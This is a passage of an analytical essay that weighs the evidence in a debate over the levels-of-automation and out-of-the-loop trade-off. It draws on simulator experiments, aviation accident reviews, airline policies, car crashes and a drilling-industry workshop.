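Endsley pointed out that each crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios. After the first, they were unlikely to be surprised by another, and the trade-off mainly concerns failures that people do not expect. The later description of the scenarios strengthens her case. The first phase was meant to let the crew observe the fault before the disturbance made it urgent. The valve mattered three times in each scenario, so a crew could encounter the problem 12 times in all.

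Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had not simply learned the solution. Some discovered that closing the block valve would help, others tried less productive methods, and some never solved the problem. Even crews that had found the solution differed in when they used it again. These differences rule out the possibility that every crew performed almost perfectly, leaving no room for automation to make a difference. They do not show that the fault surprised the crews, because a crew can expect a fault and still not know how to deal with it.

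Analyzing only each crew's first scenario would not help, because eight crews across four conditions average only two per condition. Loft noted that people often miss the first automation failure but detect later ones better. He also acknowledged that most laboratory studies, including many of his own, have the same weakness. Repetition probably reduces the harm without always eliminating it, so it weakens the null result but does not invalidate it.

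Endsley added that the experimenters had reported no test of whether the order of the conditions affected the results, and that with only eight crews they could have balanced the order only partly. The second point was wrong, because four suitable orders, each given to two crews, would have put every condition in every position equally often. The experimenters randomised the order instead, which is a legitimate method but leaves the balance to chance. With eight crews, the probability that a particular condition falls in each of the four positions exactly twice is about 4%. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that a more systematic method would have been good practice. An uneven order adds noise that can hide an effect, but it is unlikely to explain the gain in situation awareness, because the significance test allows for chance imbalances.

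The disagreement about competing work affects how both results are interpreted. Endsley wrote that the crews had no second task to draw their attention away from the procedure. If so, the gain in awareness would fit her explanation of the similar gain in 1999, and harm after a failure would be less likely.

Skraaning and Jamieson called Endsley's description "grossly incorrect". They said operators in a realistic simulator watch the whole plant for deviations while they diagnose and deal with several problems that develop at once. That is true of the second and third phases, when the crew had to handle a disturbance or a reactor shutdown as well as the valve. But the usual explanation is that people fall out of the loop while the automation is working well and they have turned to something else. The relevant period is therefore the half-hour test, and they mention no work in that phase apart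 from general monitoring. Endsley's objection still applies in a narrower form, which is that the crews were busy when they had to respond to the fault but perhaps not distracted beforehand.

Endsley listed other conditions that might have protected the crews. A checklist may be less prone to the problem than continuous control, and the experimenters may have designed displays that made the automation easy to follow. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the trade-off's predictions are universal, and that its supporters should either demonstrate them in realistic settings or modify the model. They thought Endsley's list only illustrated the point they had made in 2018.

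## Accident records and the experience of designers and airlines

Endsley responds to the suggestion that the trade-off disappears in complex work by arguing that experienced operators keep having accidents with automation. She thinks these accidents show that the problem is not an artefact of the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning appeal instead to the experience of airlines and drilling engineers.

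### Twenty-six accidents and incidents

Endsley took her main figures from Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), which describes 26 accidents and incidents, 24 of them from 1972 to 1996. She classed 58% as out-of-the-loop or situation-awareness problems, 36% as problems in directing the automation and 27% as confusion about what it was doing, with some cases in more than one group. The 36% does not match a whole number of cases (nine of 26 is 35% and ten is 38%), but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

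Some of the cases fit her argument closely. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control, hiding the approaching loss of control from the crew. The captain then disconnected it, and the aircraft dived at high speed before the crew recovered. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. When they later engaged the autopilot, still in that mode, it trimmed the nose up, although they had been trying to push it down. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

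PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of regulators and industry specialists convened by two US aviation bodies, warned that accident reports usually cannot reconstruct pilots' intentions or use of automation with much confidence. But the Nagoya crew would hardly have worked against their autopilot if they had known its mode, and some pilots have described such confusion. One quoted by Gawron reported that "confusion was in abundance" because too many functions controlled speed and descent. Professional crews clearly do lose track of automated systems, so the problem that Endsley and Kiris produced in an experiment also occurs at work.

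Endsley's percentages are much less informative. Most of the cases came from a 1996 report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had picked them as examples of human factors problems on the flight deck, so the percentages don't describe flying in general. Gawron describes two of the cases without mentioning automation. In one, a jet approaching East Granby, Connecticut, in 1995 descended too low and clipped some trees. The crew's lack of vertical guidance contributed to the accident, so more help from a machine might have prevented it.

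The shares also depend on who draws up the categories. Gawron reproduces a 1995 classification by Funk, Lyall and Riley, based on accident and incident reports, published research and a survey of experts. Only 2% of their citations concerned pilots being out of the control loop, while 23% concerned poorly designed interfaces between pilots and automation. A share of citations is not comparable with a share of accidents, but the gap is a reason not to treat 58% as a measure of the out-of-the-loop problem's importance.

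Three Airbus A320 cases show that an automation accident can have little to do with the degree of automation. The pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. Near Gatwick in 1988, a crew who intended to fly a three-degree path were in vertical-speed mode and almost landed three miles short. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees but caught the error. At Strasbourg in 1992, the crew apparently set 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed. A display that made the settings harder to confuse might have prevented all three events without changing the degree of automation. These cases support Mumaw's emphasis on interfaces at least as well as they support the trade-off.

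### The missing denominator

Gawron's list cannot show that out-of-the-loop events become more likely as automation increases, because it gives no level of automation for any case and includes no uneventful flights. For example, if highly automated aircraft had 20 accidents in nine million flights and less automated aircraft had ten in one million, the highly automated aircraft would have twice as many accidents but a much lower accident rate, about 2.2 per million flights compared with ten.

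PARC/CAST could make a limited comparison between accidents and routine flights, because trained observers had recorded what happened on 9,155 routine flights. The observers noted aircraft malfunctions on 20% of these flights, whereas investigators had identified malfunctions as a factor in 15% of the accidents the group reviewed. The percentage was probably higher for routine flights because the observers noted every malfunction they saw, including the many that crews handled successfully, while the investigators named only those that had contributed to an accident. The group cautioned against simple comparisons between the two kinds of data.

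The observers also found that crews regularly skipped required cross-checks of what they had entered in the flight computer, usually without consequence. The group compared cross-checks to seat belts. An accident review records that someone wasn't wearing one, but not how many journeys people made safely without one. Similarly, accident reports alone would show that skipped checks had preceded accidents, but not how often crews skipped checks and no accident followed.

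The trade-off needs a more specific denominator than the number of flights. It predicts how well people respond once the automation has failed, so a test requires a count of failures at each degree of automation, including those that people handled well. Accidents per flight depend both on how often the automation fails and on how well people respond, and these can change in opposite directions. The figures in this table are invented:

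| Aircraft | Failures per million flights | Failures that lead to an accident | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| More automated | 20 | 5% | 1 |

In this example, the more automated aircraft is twice as safe, but its crews cope worse with each failure, as the trade-off predicts. The critics therefore could not use aviation's safety record as evidence against the trade-off. PARC/CAST reported that the accident rate was the lowest ever and gave automation some of the credit, but crews could still have become worse at handling the failures that remain.

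### Loss of control and car crashes

In 2020 Wickens and colleagues wrote that aviation accident and incident reports often point to the variables in the trade-off as possible causes. They cited the *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group of government and industry members. The report proposed remedies based on a study of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of the aircraft's attitude (its angle to the horizon) or its energy (its speed and height).

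These 18 events were chosen because they involved loss of awareness, so they can't be used to estimate how often it leads to accidents. They also can't be used to estimate how much the other common factors raise the risk. According to *Crew State Monitoring and Line-Oriented Flight Training for Attention Management*, a NASA document, distraction or poor management of attention played a part in every event, and CAST found that crews in 15 of them did not follow standard procedures closely enough. But crews on safe flights also get distracted and depart from procedures, as the observers' records of skipped cross-checks show.

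CAST recommended 11 measures, mostly changes to training and airline procedures. None called for less automation, and several would add more, including alerts for low airspeed and steep banking, guidance on how to recover from a steep bank, and, in new aircraft whose computers relay the pilot's commands, protection against banking too far. In the four-stage model, an alert automates acquiring information, and the protection automates part of the control of the aircraft. The specialists who studied these failures of awareness evidently expected some kinds of additional automation to prevent them.

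Endsley also counts crashes of partly automated cars as a successful prediction. She cites a 2023 report by Siddiqui and Merrill of crashes involving automation that controls a car continuously, and contrasts it with the benefits Cicchino reported in 2018 for automation meant to improve drivers' awareness. This is the difference she would expect, but a collection of crashes cannot be compared with a reported benefit. A fair comparison would need crash rates for both kinds of automation on similar roads, because drivers often use partial automation on motorways, which have relatively few crashes per mile. Counting how often drivers caught the automation's mistakes at different levels of automation would come closer to testing the trade-off.

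### Comparisons between more and less automated work

Some field evidence compares different amounts of automation. PARC/CAST concluded that a highly automated airliner may be easier to fly than earlier aircraft in normal operations but is sometimes harder when something goes wrong. This conclusion is close to the trade-off, and it comes from people who know the work. But the group relied partly on interviews, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in their displays, procedures and routes as well as their automation.

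The group also cited a 1995 study in which Veillette and colleagues found significant differences in manual control between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, particularly in abnormal operations. In a companion volume on the definition of automation, Gawron (2019) describes a similar result from Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006). Young and colleagues used instructors' ratings of 110 professional pilots in simulated flight and concluded that pilots who used automation had poorer manual skills and checked their instruments less effectively. These studies are better evidence than a list of accidents because they include pilots who had not crashed. Still, pilots of different aircraft may differ in age, training and experience, and a loss of manual skill is only one way automation could make failures worse.

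Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) varied the automation available to 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to Gawron's summary, the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but had not kept the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. They navigated less well with conventional radio beacons than with the flight computer, and they were worse at recognising failures without automation. If this pattern is general, practice at handling the controls would not be enough to prepare pilots for a failure.

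One airline with a similar concern about engagement told PARC/CAST that it had its pilots fly precision approaches by hand, using a display in their line of sight, instead of letting the aircraft land itself. In its experience, they were more engaged and readier to fly the complicated manoeuvre for abandoning a landing. The trade-off implies that a crew who may have to take over should fly this way, but the airline's impression doesn't measure how much the policy helped.

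In 1990 Kjellén and colleagues reviewed research on accidents in automated production and concluded that automation tends to make accidents less frequent but more severe. This pattern resembles a tall tree falling harder, but the explanations Gawron reports are mostly physical. Automated plants can store a lot of energy, ordinary guards are often impractical, and workers may be in the danger zone without immediate control of the machines. An accident can therefore be worse even if the worker knows exactly what the automation is doing.

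### Airlines that abandoned rigid levels

The critics' best example from practice comes from the same working group, PARC/CAST, which found that several airlines had policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After using the definitions in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic control of thrust, the flight computer and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) in different combinations. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination without assigning it a level.

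If each of these four features could be on or off independently, there would be 16 combinations and 120 pairs to compare. In 65 of these pairs, one combination has all the features of the other and at least one more, so it is clearly more automated. The other 55 pairs have no obvious order. For example, an aircraft with only the autopilot on is neither clearly more nor clearly less automated than one with only automatic thrust on. Real aircraft do not allow every combination, but pilots do face choices of this kind. PARC/CAST noted that a crew confused by the automation might do best to disconnect the autopilot and leave automatic thrust on, although some policies called for switching everything off.

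The airlines' experience is reasonable evidence because they tried the definitions before rejecting them, but it is limited because the group interviewed only 11 operators and did not specify how many it meant by "several". Airlines' policies also differed widely, and the group found no single best one. The FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-10*, which later followed up the group's findings, adds that policies had specified levels of automation instead of treating automation as a tool for managing the aircraft's path. A level can help explain an idea about automation and still be a poor instruction to a pilot who has to decide what to switch off.

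These policies told pilots how to use their equipment and did not forecast how well pilots would perform. Their abandonment is therefore stronger evidence about whether levels are useful than about whether the trade-off is true. It has some bearing on prediction, because the trade-off yields no forecast for two arrangements that nobody can rank. But the forecast can still be tested where one arrangement clearly adds automation to the other. The working group's own review gives a reason to test it. The group examined 26 accidents, a different set from Gawron's, and in more than half of them investigators had found that pilots were out of the control loop and unprepared to take over.

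### Silence at a drilling workshop

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a workshop on automated drilling that the Society of Petroleum Engineers held in September 2014. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, presented Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation and Endsley and Kaber's. He said the society's technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing them over its previous five or six meetings. He then asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, was surprised and asked whether he had understood correctly. Chapman replied that the section considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

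Silence from an audience is very weak evidence. Suppose that 20% of the audience found levels useful and that half of those would have said so. If they decided independently, nobody would have spoken about 12% of the time in an audience of 20, and about 35% of the time in an audience of ten. People also watch one another before speaking, especially when the presenter seems to expect a particular answer, which makes silence more likely. Jamieson and Skraaning do not say how many people attended or how many had tried to design anything with levels.

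Chapman's account of the earlier meetings is stronger evidence, because the engineers had apparently spent some time on the idea. But it comes through one of the parties to the dispute, without a record of which design problems the engineers had tried to solve. It is evidence against Kaber's description of the models as handy, but not about how drilling crews would respond if their automation failed, since nobody at the workshop reported measuring that.

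### Why adoption of the SAE levels proves little

SAE's driving levels, whose adoption Kaber cited in favour of the models, are the obvious counterexample to both stories. Their omission of automated emergency braking matters more for prediction than for classifying cars. Engineers can leave it out consistently, so they need not disagree about a car's level. But a researcher comparing crashes at two levels would have to account separately for which cars could brake by themselves, or a difference in emergency braking could look like an effect of the level.

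The airlines also began by adopting levels. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the airlines changed their minds only after gaining operational experience. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning left open whether the SAE standard would do better on the road than levels had done in aviation and drilling. There is some reason to think it could, because a driver usually has fewer automated features to combine than an airline pilot does. Lasting use would be good evidence that the levels help people describe cars, but only observations of drivers taking over at different levels could show whether the levels predict how well drivers take over.
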